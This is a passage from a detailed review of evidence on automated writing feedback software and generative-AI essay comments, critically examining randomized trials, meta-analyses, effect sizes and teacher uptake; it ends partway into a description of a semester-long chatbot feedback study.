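| High | 92 | 19.3 | 70.5% | – | 29.5% |

Having a teacher in the MI Write group made no detectable difference to these movements. The researchers fitted one model with separate probabilities for each group and another with the same probabilities for both. The model with shared probabilities did better on the Bayesian information criterion, which balances how well a model fits the data against how many numbers it has to estimate.

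This is weaker evidence than a direct estimate of the effect. With 2,487 students, the penalty for twelve additional probabilities is 12 × ln(2,487), or about 94 points, so the criterion could easily fail to detect a modest effect. The profiles are also so far apart that a student who became 5 points more confident would usually stay in the same one, so this result doesn't contradict Mathematica's finding about confidence.

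Two details of the trial could have biased the comparison. First, by chance, 78 percent of the students in the MI Write group were eighth graders, compared with 58 percent in the other group. This probably mattered little, because the groups had nearly identical essay scores in the fall. Second, PEG scored the essays for the profile analysis, which should have favored MI Write. PEG's scores correlated well with those of human raters (0.78 in the fall and 0.84 in the spring), but students who had practiced with its feedback might still have learned to write in ways that raise its scores. Even so, they were no more likely than the other group to move to a higher profile.

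MI Write might have worked if teachers had used it as planned. If it improved writing by 0.3 standard deviations in classes that followed the whole plan and did nothing in the others, and 6 of the 19 teachers followed the plan, the average effect would be 0.3 × 6/19, or about 0.09. A trial with 37 teachers would probably not detect an effect that small. Cruz Cordero and colleagues suggest that the program has no effect on motivation and ability below some minimum amount of use. That is possible, but comparing heavy and light users within the trial wouldn't settle it, because the teachers who managed to assign eight essays may have had better-organized schools or fewer absences, and random assignment doesn't protect that comparison against such differences. A district deciding whether to buy the program should care mostly about the average effect, unless it has a plan for getting teachers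 to use it more.

The program cost about $16.95 per student, including the license and the company's training for teachers. That would have been $2.12 per essay if every student had written the eight planned essays, however many times they revised, and $8.48 if they had written only two. The $16.95 apparently leaves out teachers' time. Training and coaching took roughly 8 to 10 hours per teacher, and each teacher had about 66 students in the trial. At an assumed $40 an hour, this adds another $5 to $6 per student, not counting lesson planning.

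### Ecree in the same year

Mathematica also worked with Ecree, a competing company, on a randomized trial of Ecree's feedback program in 2021–22. The trial included 1,828 students in grades 8 to 11 in two districts. In *Teaching and Learning Writing with Ecree* (2023), Musaddiq concludes that the program "likely improved" students' writing, especially among those who started with weaker skills. The numbers come from Newsela, which now sells a later version of the program as Newsela Writing. Newsela's 2025 summary is headlined "Newsela Writing boosts student writing and earns teacher support".

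| Score on end-of-year essay | Effect size (g), all students | p-value | Effect size (g), weaker writers | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.25 | 0.162 | 0.39 | 0.066 |
| Organization | 0.35 | 0.102 | 0.47 | 0.050 |
| Evidence | 0.37 | 0.083 | 0.52 | 0.031 |

"Boosts" is too strong; "likely improved" is more defensible. The overall p-value implies a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.10 to 0.60, so the data are reasonably compatible with no effect, or with a larger one than most educational software achieves. If we knew nothing else about such programs, this result would make a positive effect about 92 percent likely, even though it isn't statistically significant.

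The best result, for weaker writers' use of evidence, deserves some caution because it was one of six and because teachers had the opposite impression. They told interviewers that the feedback helped most when students already had basic reading and writing skills, and Mathematica's *Implementing Ecree in the Classroom* suggests that the program may be most useful for advanced writers. Weaker writers may have benefited in ways their teachers didn't notice, but the difference between the groups could also be due to chance.

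The trials don't establish that Ecree is better than MI Write. They involved different students and schools, and the estimate of Ecree's effect is uncertain enough that the true effect could be disappointing. Teachers in the Ecree trial also used the program less than intended, and some said they didn't have enough time to learn it.

### What kept teachers from using the programs

The 19 teachers in the MI Write trial were generally positive about the software, so dislike explains little of the low use. Wilson, Delgado and colleagues conclude that finding a program useful and easy to use may not be enough for a teacher to use it well.

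Mathematica's *Implementing MI Write in the Classroom* (2023) identifies poor fit between the program and the curriculum as a key barrier to using it. An English teacher may have a fixed sequence of texts and tests to get through, with little room for essays. Eight essays with two revisions each would take up much of such a course even if the software did all the marking, because students still need class time to write. Palermo and Wilson cite earlier research suggesting that pressure to keep up with a curriculum that gives writing little attention can outweigh the time AWE saves.

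Monthly coaching made it easier for teachers to work MI Write into their lessons, and Red Clay's experience suggested that they also needed continuing training. Results from another program, Turnitin's Revision Assistant, are consistent with a benefit from support. Mayfield and Butler's *Districtwide Implementations Outperform Isolated Use of Automated Feedback in High School Writing* examined 33 Californian high schools in 2016–17. Where whole districts adopted the program, results improved faster than the state average on several measures, including overall English performance. However, both researchers worked for Turnitin, and districts that organize a joint adoption may be better run in other ways, so support may not be the whole explanation.

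Teachers also had doubts about the feedback. Those in Red Clay noticed that MI Write's comments didn't always match their own, and teachers using Ecree found its feedback less useful when it didn't match their grading standards. Digital Promise's *Automated Essay Scoring in Middle School Writing* (2023) reports that an automated tool generally gave middle school essays higher scores than 16 teachers did. A student who gets a high score from the software and a low grade from the teacher has good reason to ask which to believe, and the teacher has to spend time answering.

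Some teachers particularly doubted MI Write's scores for English learners and students with disabilities. There is some evidence to support the concern about English learners. Zhang and Wilson's *Assessing the Accuracy of Automated Writing Evaluation in Predicting English Language Arts Proficiency* tested whether MI Write scores could identify students who would fail to reach proficiency on a state English test, and found that the predictions were acceptable overall but less consistent for English learners. In Red Clay, the scores predicted state test results well even after researchers accounted for the previous year's results. A school could therefore use the scores to find students who need help, whether or not the feedback improves their writing.

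### Comments on spelling and comments on ideas

Vendors and researchers often describe the software as handling spelling and grammar while the teacher comments on ideas. The evidence that teachers divide the work this way is mixed. Wilson and Czik (2016) found that teachers whose classes used PEG Writing devoted a greater proportion of their feedback to higher-level writing skills. In a comparison of sixth-grade classes described in MI Write's *Research Review*, teachers using MI Write commented more on content than those using Google Docs, but their students' writing was no better.

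Link and colleagues (2022) compared a class of second-language writers who got feedback from software and a teacher with a class who got feedback only from a teacher. The software did not significantly increase the teacher's comments on content and organization. Gains in accuracy lasted only in the class with both kinds of feedback, but because each condition had only one class, differences between the teachers or students could explain the result.

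There are good reasons the division might not happen. A teacher who doesn't trust the error flags will keep checking the grammar, and one who is short of time may use the software to finish marking earlier. Commenting on ideas is also harder than circling misspellings, and many teachers have had little training in it, which extra time doesn't make up for.

How teachers use the feedback may matter more than how many comments they add. Some only check it against the essay, remove mistakes and pass the rest on, much as teaching assistants can accept, edit or discard suggestions in the University of Michigan's FeedbackWriter. This protects students from bad advice but leaves them to work out how to follow the good advice.

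A teacher can also build a lesson on the feedback. Suppose MI Write prompts 20 students in a class of 25 to check whether their essays have a clear conclusion. The teacher reads a few of the essays, sees that the conclusions just repeat the introductions, and spends 15 minutes writing a better conclusion with the class. The students then revise their own. The teacher has to read the essays because the program's six scores overlap too much to show whether organization is the class's particular weakness.

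The trial's logs could not distinguish between these two uses. They counted the assignments teachers gave and the essays they commented on, so a teacher who wrote "good job" on every essay would have looked more active than one who taught the lesson on conclusions. Mathematica's finding that MI Write was most useful as a supplement to teachers' feedback is consistent with the importance of teaching, but it came from people's reports rather than a comparison between groups.

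### Teaching strategies alongside the software

Palermo and Thomson (2018) tested a more systematic way to combine the software with teaching, in an eight-week study of argumentative writing in North Carolina middle schools. One group of classes used NC Write with their usual lessons, in which students planned, drafted and revised. A second group used it with a shortened form of Self-Regulated Strategy Development, in which teachers explain and demonstrate strategies for planning and writing an argument, then help students until they can use them alone. A third group had the usual lessons without the software.

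| | Usual writing lessons | Strategy lessons |
|---|---|---|
| With NC Write | Better final essays than without it | Best final essays |
| Without NC Write | Weakest final essays | No such group |

Palermo and Wilson report that the students who learned strategies also wrote longer essays with more of the basic elements of an argument. This suggests that students do better when someone teaches them how to do what the feedback asks. It also fits what happened with eRevise, where most students tried to explain their evidence but didn't know how.

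The empty cell in the table is a group that had strategy lessons but no software. Without it, the study can't show whether NC Write added anything to the lessons, which on their own might have produced equally good essays. It also can't show that the two work especially well together, because it can't test whether the software helps more in strategy classes than in ordinary ones.

Palermo and Wilson later used data from the two groups with NC Write to follow students' first drafts over successive essays, which is a better test of learning than improvement between drafts. First drafts improved at similar rates in both groups. This is somewhat surprising, because the strategy group wrote better final essays. The strategies may have helped early on, after which both groups improved at the same pace, or the two analyses may have measured different things. Practice alone could also explain the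 improvement, because the new analysis left out the classes without the software.

In *Recommendations for Integrating Automated Writing Evaluation with Evidence-Based Instructional Practice* (2024), Wilson, Cruz Cordero and colleagues advise teachers to teach the scoring criteria and writing strategies, add their own feedback, and have students set goals and track their progress. The advice is sensible, but following it takes much more class time, which teachers in both 2021–22 trials already lacked. A school with money for either a software license or training in strategy teaching still can't tell from these studies which to buy first. To find out, researchers would have to repeat the comparison with the missing fourth group.

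## What the studies show when their results are combined

Few studies of AWE are both large enough and well enough controlled to show whether it works. Several meta-analyses have therefore pooled results across studies. Most estimate an average effect on students' writing of around half a standard deviation, but the large trials in schools found much smaller effects.

### Averages from 0.38 to 0.86

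Graham, Hebert and Harris (*Formative Assessment and Writing*, 2015) found an average effect of 0.38 for computer feedback in grades 1 to 8. Li (*Still a fallible tool?*, 2023) and Xue (*Towards automated writing evaluation*, 2024) found slightly higher effects from many more studies. Ngo, Chen and Lai (*The effectiveness of automated writing evaluation in EFL/ESL writing*, 2024) looked only at people writing in English as a second or foreign language. Zhai and Ma (2022) found the largest effect, and Fleckenstein, Liebenow and Meyer (*Automated feedback and writing*) found one in the middle of the range.

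| Meta-analysis | Students | Studies | Average effect (g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graham and colleagues | Grades 1 to 8 | 4 | 0.38 |
| Xue | Mixed | 29 | 0.42 |
| Li | Mixed | 25 | 0.43 |
| Fleckenstein and colleagues | Secondary and university | 20 | 0.55 |
| Ngo and colleagues | Second-language writers | 24 | 0.59 |
| Zhai and Ma | Secondary and university | 26 | 0.86 |

A newer average, 0.36 from Scherer, Graham and Busse (2026), in *Can algorithm-based feedback help students to write better?*, also covers generative AI.

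There is little evidence behind the 0.38. Graham and colleagues would not calculate an average from fewer than four studies, and only two studies of computer feedback met their criteria. To reach four, they added one study that compared the same students with and without the feedback, and another that compared users and non-users after the fact. Three of the four studies tested Summary Street and one tested MY Access!, so the result is mostly about summaries and provides little evidence about essays. The four studies included 463 students in all. On average, they met 30 percent of the researchers' quality criteria, and one met none.

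The same meta-analysis found an effect of 0.87 for feedback from adults, based on seven studies with 339 students in total. This is more than twice the effect it found for feedback from computers. The 0.87 is often quoted as the effect of feedback from teachers, including by Cruz Cordero and colleagues, but in one of the studies the adults were parents. In three others, teachers told students how well they were learning to write paragraphs. Only one study tested teachers' feedback on students' texts, and that feedback covered spelling, correct word sequences and the number of words written, most of which a computer could have counted.

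Graham and colleagues warn against ranking the kinds of feedback, because none of the studies compared them directly. The 0.87 also looks high next to a later analysis by Graham and others, which found an effect of 0.34 for feedback from instructors, peers and groups, according to Tech & Learning's *New Research*. The later figure does not cover feedback from computers.

### Why the averages differ

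The meta-analyses included different kinds of studies. Zhai and Ma used only scores for overall writing quality, while Fleckenstein and colleagues also counted separate scores for content and language. The 20 studies in Fleckenstein and colleagues' analysis covered some very different tools, including Summary Street, Criterion, a chatbot and a program that gives feedback as concept maps. Ngo and colleagues found a large effect on vocabulary (0.83) and a small one on grammar and mechanics (0.27), though effects did not differ significantly between outcomes. A meta-analysis with a different mix of tools and outcomes could therefore get a different average even if it used the same methods.

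The researchers also differed in whether they adjusted for how well students wrote at the start. Fleckenstein and colleagues subtracted the difference between the groups' starting scores wherever a study reported them. When they ignored those scores, the average rose from 0.55 to 0.77. The two averages did not differ significantly, but the rise suggests that the students who got AWE were often better writers to begin with. Zhai and Ma ignored starting scores, which may help explain their 0.86, but Ngo and colleagues also ignored them and got 0.59, so this can't be the whole explanation.

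The last difference is in how the reviews handle studies that report several results for the same students. Suppose one study scores 40 students' essays in six ways and finds an effect of 1.0 each time, while three other studies each report a single effect of 0.2. Treating all nine results as independent gives an average of 0.73, but giving each study equal weight gives 0.40. Fleckenstein and colleagues, like Ngo and colleagues, used a three-level model, which separates variation between students, between results from the same study and between studies. They suggest that not using such a model is part of the reason Zhai and Ma got a higher average. This is possible, but Zhai and Ma counted only overall quality, which should have left them with fewer results per study.

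The differences between the averages may not need much explaining, though, because the 95 percent confidence interval around the 0.55 runs from 0.19 to 0.91, which includes every other average in the table. The meta-analyses also share some studies, so their rough agreement is weaker confirmation than six separate results would be. For instance, Wade-Stein and Kintsch's study of Summary Street is in both the 2015 and the 2023 meta-analyses.

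Ngo and colleagues also report an effect of 0.98 from comparing the same students before and after they used AWE. There was no comparison group, so this figure also includes the effects of ordinary lessons and practice.

### What a new study would find

The average effect of 0.55 is a poor guide to what would happen in any particular place. The 84 results that Fleckenstein and colleagues collected ranged from −1.73 to 2.99, and 25 were zero or negative. They estimate that differences between studies account for 81 percent of the variation, while chance differences in which students each study included account for only 15 percent.

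A prediction interval takes these differences into account. The true effects varied between studies, with a variance of 0.51, and between results from the same study, with a variance of 0.02. The average itself is also uncertain, with a standard error of 0.17. Adding up the three variances and taking the square root gives the standard deviation for the true effect in a new study, and the interval extends about 2.1 of these in each direction:

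$$0.55 \pm 2.1\sqrt{0.51 + 0.02 + 0.17^2} = 0.55 \pm 1.57$$

The resulting prediction interval is −1.02 to 2.12, as the researchers report. The multiplier is 2.1 rather than the more familiar 1.96 because there were only 20 studies. The confidence interval is much narrower because it uses only the standard error, the uncertainty about the average.

The same numbers give a rough estimate of how often AWE would do harm. The standard deviation of the true effects is √0.53, or 0.73, so zero is about three quarters of a standard deviation below the average. If the effects follow a bell curve, between 22 and 23 percent of them are below zero, meaning that students would write worse with AWE than without it in more than a fifth of settings. That share is very uncertain. It would be 40 percent if the average effect were 0.19, and 11 percent if it were 0.91.

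This should not be read as the share of schools where the software harms students, because the same curve implies that AWE improves writing by more than one standard deviation in 27 percent of settings. That is enough to move a student from the middle of the class to above 84 percent of it. Gains that large in so many settings aren't believable for feedback software, so some of the spread must come from the studies themselves.

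One likely source is studies that compare one class with another. Suppose that 10 percent of the variation in students' writing is between classes, because of their teachers and other factors. The difference between two classes that used the same software would then have a standard deviation of √(2 × 0.1), or about 0.45. A meta-analysis counts that difference as an effect of AWE. Subtracting the starting scores removes any difference that existed before the study, but not the effect of a better teacher during it. Graham and colleagues adjusted for students who shared a class, but Fleckenstein and colleagues describe no such adjustment.

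### Differences between groups of studies

Fleckenstein and colleagues also divided the results into groups to see whether AWE worked better under some conditions. Each p-value in the table is for the difference between the two groups in a pair.

| Group of results | Average effect (g) | 95% confidence interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revised text | 0.27 | −0.21 to 0.76 | 0.19 |
| New text | 0.65 | 0.20 to 1.10 | |
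| Tested straight afterwards | 0.57 | 0.22 to 0.93 | 0.10 |
| Tested again later | 0.27 | −0.42 to 0.95 | |
| Compared with no feedback | 0.59 | 0.26 to 0.91 | 0.68 |
| Compared with other feedback | 0.40 | −1.93 to 2.73 | |
| One or two sessions | 0.18 | −0.16 to 0.51 | 0.25 |
| More than two sessions | 0.66 | 0.20 to 1.12 | |
| First language | 0.40 | 0.12 to 0.68 | 0.37 |
| Second language | 0.72 | −0.07 to 1.51 | |
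| Secondary school | 0.50 | 0.09 to 0.92 | 0.85 |
| University | 0.58 | 0.04 to 1.11 | |

None of the differences is significant, including those among scores for overall quality (0.50), content (0.57) and language (0.61). The effect on new texts is significant and the effect on revised texts is not, but this doesn't show that the two effects differ from each other. The researchers take the pattern as a sign that AWE affects learning to write rather than immediate performance.

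Even if the effect is really smaller on revised texts than on new ones, the cause may be the length of the studies rather than the kind of text. Single-session studies usually test a revision, while a semester-long study can test a new essay. Fleckenstein and colleagues had too few studies to separate the two explanations.

The lower effect on later tests doesn't show that the benefits fade, either. Only 18 results came from such tests, and they are compatible with anything from moderate harm to a very large gain. (The paper's discussion wrongly describes the immediate effect as not significantly different from zero. Its results show that it was.)

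The comparison with other feedback would matter most to schools, since their students usually get some comments already, but it is the least informative row in the table. It includes only 16 of the 84 results, and the "other feedback" could come from a teacher, a classmate or a simpler version of the same software. Its interval, from −1.93 to 2.73, is so wide that it excludes almost no plausible effect.

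### Small studies and large trials

The 20 studies had a total of 2,828 students, an average of 141 per study. Four randomized trials described earlier, two of Criterion in American high schools, one of MI Write and one of Ecree, had a total of about 6,800. The larger Criterion trial found an effect of about 0.10 on overall writing quality, and the other found no significant difference on a state exam. The Ecree trial found an effect of 0.25, which was not significant, and MI Write's effects on writing quality were inconsistent.

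The larger Criterion trial and the Ecree trial reported enough data for a rough combined estimate. Weighting each by its precision gives an effect of about 0.14 standard deviations, with a 95 percent interval from −0.04 to 0.32, which is well below half a standard deviation.

The 2023 meta-analysis has such a wide prediction interval that no single trial contradicts it. Its results imply an effect of 0.25 or less in about a third of settings. But the probability that all four trials would have effects that small by chance is only about 1 in 75, so large trials of AWE seem to differ systematically from the studies in the meta-analysis.

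None of the four is among the 20 studies. The two Criterion trials were old enough to be included, but Fleckenstein and colleagues included only articles in scholarly journals, and ETS had published the larger trial as a research report. Graham and colleagues couldn't include that trial's result because its students were in ninth grade, but they used its data to estimate how similar students in the same class are.

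Adding the two Criterion trials would have changed the average surprisingly little. In this kind of meta-analysis, the weight of a study is roughly

$$w = \frac{1}{0.53 + v}$$

where 0.53 is the variance of the true effects and $v$ is the variance due to the study's limited sample. For a study with 60 students, $v$ is about 0.067 and the weight is 1.68. For one with 1,464 students, $v$ is about 0.003 and the weight is 1.88. A trial with 24 times as many students thus counts only 12 percent more. If the larger Criterion trial had an effect of 0.10 and the other had none, including both would lower the average from 0.55 to about 0.50. Weighting by the number of students instead would lower it to about 0.32.

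Weighting the studies nearly equally makes sense if each is a fair test of AWE in a different setting, because a large study of one setting shouldn't dominate the combined result. It makes less sense if the small studies are also of lower quality.

Larger studies also found smaller effects for another program that Graham and colleagues reviewed, the 6+1 Trait Writing model, in which teachers and students analyze writing by qualities such as ideas and organization. Two studies with 81 and 132 students found effects of 0.18 and 0.19. Two with 1,592 and 4,161 students found effects of 0.10 and 0.04, although the researchers who ran the largest study put its effect at 0.11. Four studies are too few to prove a pattern, but a school that relied on the two smaller ones would have expected a larger effect than the larger studies found.

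### Possible reasons for the difference

Small studies exaggerate effects if researchers publish mainly the successes. Without that selection, chance is as likely to lower a result as to raise it. Suppose AWE has a true effect of 0.2 and many teams test it with 20 students in each group. A measured effect has to exceed about 0.62 to be significant, and only about one study in 11 will find one that large. If journals published only those studies, the published effects would average 0.77. With 750 students in each group, publishing only significant results would hardly change the average.

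Fleckenstein and colleagues looked for publication bias by testing whether less precise studies reported larger effects. They found no significant relationship, and the less precise studies tended to report slightly smaller effects. Many results weren't positive, which also shows that journals don't publish only successes. But the test covers only the studies in the collection, so it can't measure the effects in reports, dissertations and abandoned projects that the search left out. The researchers acknowledge that a proper check would have to include unpublished work. Among the four studies behind the 0.38, the only dissertation had the largest effect, 0.44, which is a small hint against a strong bias.

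Short studies don't explain the difference. If anything, the shortest ones had the smallest effects, and Ngo and colleagues found a slightly negative effect for use of up to two weeks. However, the 2023 meta-analysis counted any study with more than two sessions as "long", and none lasted more than a semester. The trials of MI Write and Ecree lasted most of a school year, long enough for the software to stop being new.

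Tests that closely match what a tool teaches could also produce larger effects. This is clearly relevant to Summary Street, since students practiced writing summaries and researchers then scored their summaries. A state English exam also tests reading, so a real improvement in writing would raise its score only a little. But the larger Criterion trial, the MI Write trial and the Ecree trial all had students write essays, so the choice of test can't explain their results. The 2023 meta-analysis also didn't find clearly larger effects on language, which many of the tools correct, than on content.

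A tool has an obvious advantage when its own engine scores the essays used to evaluate it. The 2023 analysis doesn't group results by whether the scores were human or automated, so how much this advantage contributed to the average is unknown. But in the analysis by Cruz Cordero and colleagues, MI Write had no detectable effect even though its own engine scored the essays.

Much of the evidence came from university students and language learners. In the 2023 analysis, 61 of the 84 results came from universities and none from primary schools as a separate group. Ngo and colleagues had only three results from secondary schools, and Zhai and Ma had six. Language learners may well benefit more, since they make more of the errors that software can detect, and the averages of 0.72 and 0.40 are consistent with that. But the type of student probably explains at most part of the difference, because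 0.40 is still well above what the large trials found, and the effects at secondary schools and universities were similar.

How much students used the software is a more plausible explanation. In a small study, a researcher can make sure every student writes, reads the feedback and revises. In the MI Write trial, many teachers assigned less than the plan required, which would have reduced any benefit. The meta-analyses can't test this because they group studies by duration rather than by how much students used the tool.

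The comparison groups probably matter too. In the 2023 meta-analysis, 68 of the 84 results compared AWE with no feedback. In the large trials, the comparison students had their normal English lessons, and many would have received comments from their teachers. To show an effect there, AWE had to do better than those comments, as it would have to in most schools that buy it.

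## Trials of feedback written by generative AI

None of the four large trials tested feedback from a language model, and nearly all the studies in the meta-analyses were about older software. A language model can comment on content without the word lists that eRevise needs or a set of scored essays. A teacher can supply the assignment, the scoring guide and a draft, and get comments in ordinary sentences on the draft's ideas, even if the assignment is new.

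The comments can differ each time, because the program writes them one word (or part of a word) at a time and picks each word partly at random. A setting called the temperature, $T$, controls how random the choice is:

$$q_i = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

$p_i$ is the model's own probability for a word, and $q_i$ is the probability that the program picks it. Suppose the next word in a comment could be "evidence", at 60 percent, or "detail", at 40 percent. At a temperature of 1, two runs in five produce "detail", and the rest of the comment may take a different direction. At 0.05, the odds in favor of "evidence" rise from 1.5 to 1 to about 3,300 to 1 (1.5²⁰), so the program almost always picks it. The lower temperature makes the comments more repeatable but not more accurate.

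The accuracy of AI feedback is a problem. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which students judged comments on their academic writing without knowing whether AI or their instructors had written them. The students rejected more than 40 percent of the AI's comments and less than 20 percent of the instructors'. Steiss and colleagues (2024) compared comments from ChatGPT and trained people on 200 secondary school essays. According to *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026), the people's comments were better on four of five criteria, and ChatGPT's matched them only on the fifth, keeping to the scoring criteria.

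A language model can also write a better sentence or essay for the student. Whether it does depends largely on its instructions.

### Comments that teaching assistants approve

Lu and colleagues tested a system called FeedbackWriter in an introductory economics course at the University of Michigan between January and April 2025. The course had 354 students and 11 teaching assistants. Students wrote two essays applying economic concepts to real events and revised each one after getting comments. The scoring guides covered the economics but not the quality of the prose.

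FeedbackWriter uses GPT-4o at a temperature of 0.05. For each item in the scoring guide, it finds the sentences in the essay that address the item, checks whether the essay satisfies it, and drafts a comment. If the item is missing, the comment must hint at it without giving away the answer. For example, when a student discussed only how a tax would affect consumers, the draft comment began, "Who is bearing the burden of the tax?"

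The teaching assistant sees the highlighted sentences, the judgment and the draft comment, next to a stock comment from earlier semesters. The box for the final comment starts empty. The teaching assistant can insert either suggestion, edit it or write something else, so students see only what a person has approved.

The researchers randomly assigned the assistants, who each taught one section of the course, to work with or without AI suggestions on the first essay, then swapped the groups for the second. Assistants without the suggestions used the same screen layout and had the same scoring guides and stock comments in a spreadsheet. The comparison is demanding because all the assistants had earned an A or A+ in the course and taken a semester of training in giving feedback.

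| | With AI suggestions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Comments per first draft, essay 1 | 10.5 | 6.6 |
| Comments per first draft, essay 2 | 15.1 | 7.5 |
| Average score, first draft | 47% | 50% |
| Average score, final draft | 69% | 67% |
| Average improvement | 23 points | 17 points |
| Average score on later quiz | 59% | 56% |

(The improvement doesn't exactly match the difference between the averages because of rounding.)

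The final drafts differed by only 2 points, but the students whose assistants had AI suggestions started 3 points lower. After adjusting for this gap and for differences between students, assistants and essays, Lu and colleagues estimate that the suggestions raised final scores by 5 points (p < 0.001). Five points is equivalent to nearly two more of the roughly 35 items in the scoring guide.

They report this as an effect size of 0.50, enough to move a student from the 50th to the 70th percentile. This seems too high. Final scores had a standard deviation of 17 points, so 5 points is about 0.3 standard deviations, enough to move a student to about the 62nd percentile. An effect size of 0.50 would require a standard deviation of about 10 points. The researchers may have used the variation left over after adjustments, which is smaller than the variation between students' actual scores. An effect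 of 0.3 compared with comments from trained people would still be impressive.

It isn't clear whether the AI's wording caused the improvement. Assistants who saw suggestions wrote far more comments, and their feedback averaged 286 words, compared with 157 for the other assistants. Students might have improved as much if the other assistants had written more. But assistants spent about the same time on each essay in both conditions, so the system's benefit may be that it lets them write more feedback in that time.

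### GPT-4o as the judge of its own advice

GPT-4o also scored the drafts, by the same procedure FeedbackWriter uses to decide which items are missing. Lu and colleagues preferred its scores to the assistants' own, which varied a lot between assistants. They argue that a model's known preference for its own writing shouldn't matter much, because students wrote the essays and the comments didn't contain the answers.

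The scores could favor FeedbackWriter in another way. Suppose GPT-4o wrongly requires the term "deadweight loss" where a plain description would do. The assistant passes on a comment about it, the student adds the term, and GPT-4o counts the item as satisfied, though an economist might see no improvement. A student in the comparison group could have written an equally good essay but would not have been told about the term. Studies of Criterion that relied on e-rater's scores had the same weakness.

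To check the scores, an expert spent more than 13 hours judging 60 of the essays. GPT-4o agreed with 84.6 percent of the expert's 2,100 judgments, so they disagreed on about five items per essay. Random scoring errors would only make the difference between the groups harder to detect, but errors that affect both the comments and the scores could exaggerate it. The newer models GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro agreed with the expert only about one percentage point more often, so using them would not have removed the problem. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison needs repeating with reliable human scores.

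### No sign of more learning

The trial did not measure transfer to a new essay written without help. The closest measure was an optional quiz on the economics in each essay, which students took the day after handing in their final drafts. Human graders marked the quiz without knowing which students had received AI-assisted comments.

Quiz scores showed no benefit from the AI-assisted comments. The AI group's 3-point advantage in the table is misleading because the second quiz was much harder, with scores about 35 points lower, and it accounted for 49 percent of the AI group's results and 59 percent of the comparison group's. That imbalance alone would produce a difference of a little over 3 points. In the researchers' model, which adjusts for it, the AI group scored 0.7 points lower (p = 0.31).

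That model also adjusts for the quality of the final draft, so if AI-assisted comments helped students learn by improving their revisions, the adjustment would hide that benefit. But in the model, a final draft 5 points better goes with a quiz score only 0.45 points higher (0.09 × 5), so any benefit hidden this way would be small.

Lu and colleagues suggest that one revision gives a student too little practice with each concept, and that a longer trial might show an effect. This is plausible, but the quiz results did not support the University of Michigan's announcement that such a system can "improve learning outcomes". That claim is justified only if a better revision counts as learning.

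The researchers could also have used the swap as a small test of transfer. When students first drafted the second essay, about half had already received AI-assisted comments on the first. If those comments had taught them to apply economic concepts more thoroughly, these students should have written better first drafts than the others.

### What approval by staff added

The assistants inserted 3,141 of the AI's comments, about half of all the comments they sent, and 1,348 stock comments. They changed 806 comments after inserting them. Many of the changes were to comments on answers that were nearly right. When a student called two goods "substitutes" but the guide required "substitutes in consumption", the AI's question was too vague to show what was missing, so an assistant added, "What kind of substitutes are they?" If a student had misunderstood a whole concept, assistants replaced several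 narrow comments with one about the concept.

The assistants kept 88.7 percent of GPT-4o's judgments and reversed the other 11.3 percent. They may have missed some errors, because the expert who checked 60 essays disagreed with the model on 15.4 percent of items. However, the assistants said they made up their own minds before looking at the AI's judgment. They also preferred the AI to be too strict rather than too lenient, because they could easily dismiss a false alarm but might skip over an item it had wrongly approved.

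Nobody in the trial received unapproved comments from GPT-4o, so the trial can't show how much approval helped. This matters because unapproved comments would cost almost nothing, whereas a university that adopts FeedbackWriter gets more detailed comments but saves no staff time, at least with the version in the trial.

To prepare the system, the team also met the instructor every week for four months and rewrote scoring guides that had been clear enough for people but not for GPT-4o. For example, they replaced the instruction to "perform a thorough welfare analysis" with a list of what the student had to explain. Lu and colleagues expect the system to work less well where good writing is hard to reduce to such a list, as in the personal essays and open-ended arguments that make up much of what English teachers assign.

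### Twenty thousand drafts and few readers

Students can ignore AI comments as easily as they ignored Criterion's. Coyne, Galvan-Sosa and colleagues (2026, *How Well Does AI-Generated Feedback Work?*) gave feedback on grammar to 1,899 university students in a compulsory online English course. The software produced 144,790 comments on the students' 20,255 drafts. Students viewed only 13 percent of the comments, and about half never opened the feedback page.

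The figure was similar in schools. Jansen, Horbach and Meyer (2025), in *Feedback from Generative AI*, analyzed 655 writing tasks that teachers had set for 14,236 students in grades 1 to 12. After getting AI feedback, around half the students did not change a single character. The share hardly varied with grade, type of task or the characteristics of the feedback, so better comments alone may not get more students to revise.

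Coyne and colleagues compared three systems for writing comments on student essays. In all three, GPT-4o first corrected the student's sentences. One system then filled in ready-made templates, and the other two had GPT-4o explain the errors. Each student got a different system from one essay to the next. Four experienced teachers rated a sample of the comments, and students could click "like" or "dislike".

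| | Templates | GPT-4o, simple version | GPT-4o, one comment per edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers' overall rating (out of 5) | 3.14 | 4.51 | 4.36 |
| Explains what is wrong and why | 28% | 99% | 98% |
| Includes the correction | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| Students' reactions that were likes | 90% | 95% | 93% |

The teachers judged between 92 and 98 percent of the underlying corrections to be valid. Lavolette and colleagues found that 89 percent of Criterion's flags marked a real error, though on different students' essays. But almost every comment from GPT-4o gave the student the correct wording to type in, while Criterion often left the student to find it.

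Teachers' ratings of individual comments were a poor match for students' reactions. Comments that students liked had an average rating of 4.12, compared with 3.83 for those they disliked and 4.04 for those they viewed without reacting. None of these differences was significant. Coyne and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of rating measure fundamentally different things, and that experts' approval may not show whether learners find a comment helpful.

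The data are too weak to support the first part of that conclusion. Students reacted to only about 3 percent of the comments they viewed, and the study recorded just 45 dislikes. Ten heavy users probably supplied around a third of the reactions. The teachers also agreed with one another only moderately (0.45 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), and ratings that noisy can't closely match any other measure. Overall, teachers and students ranked the three systems in the same order. The second part is still sensible, because a comment can be accurate and well explained without helping the person reading it.

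The study had no comparison group and no test before and after the course, so neither rating shows which comments taught students more English.

### A semester of asking chatbots for comments

Students' opinion of AI feedback may also change once it stops being new. *Student Evaluation of Repeated AI Feedback Across a Semester of Writing* (Karjus, Leoste and Õun, 2026) followed 283 first-year humanities students at an Estonian university through 13 assignments in autumn 2025. For each assignment, students wrote a short reflective essay on the week's lecture, pasted a standard prompt into a chatbot to get feedback, and added a sentence or two about whether the feedback was useful. Most used ChatGPT.

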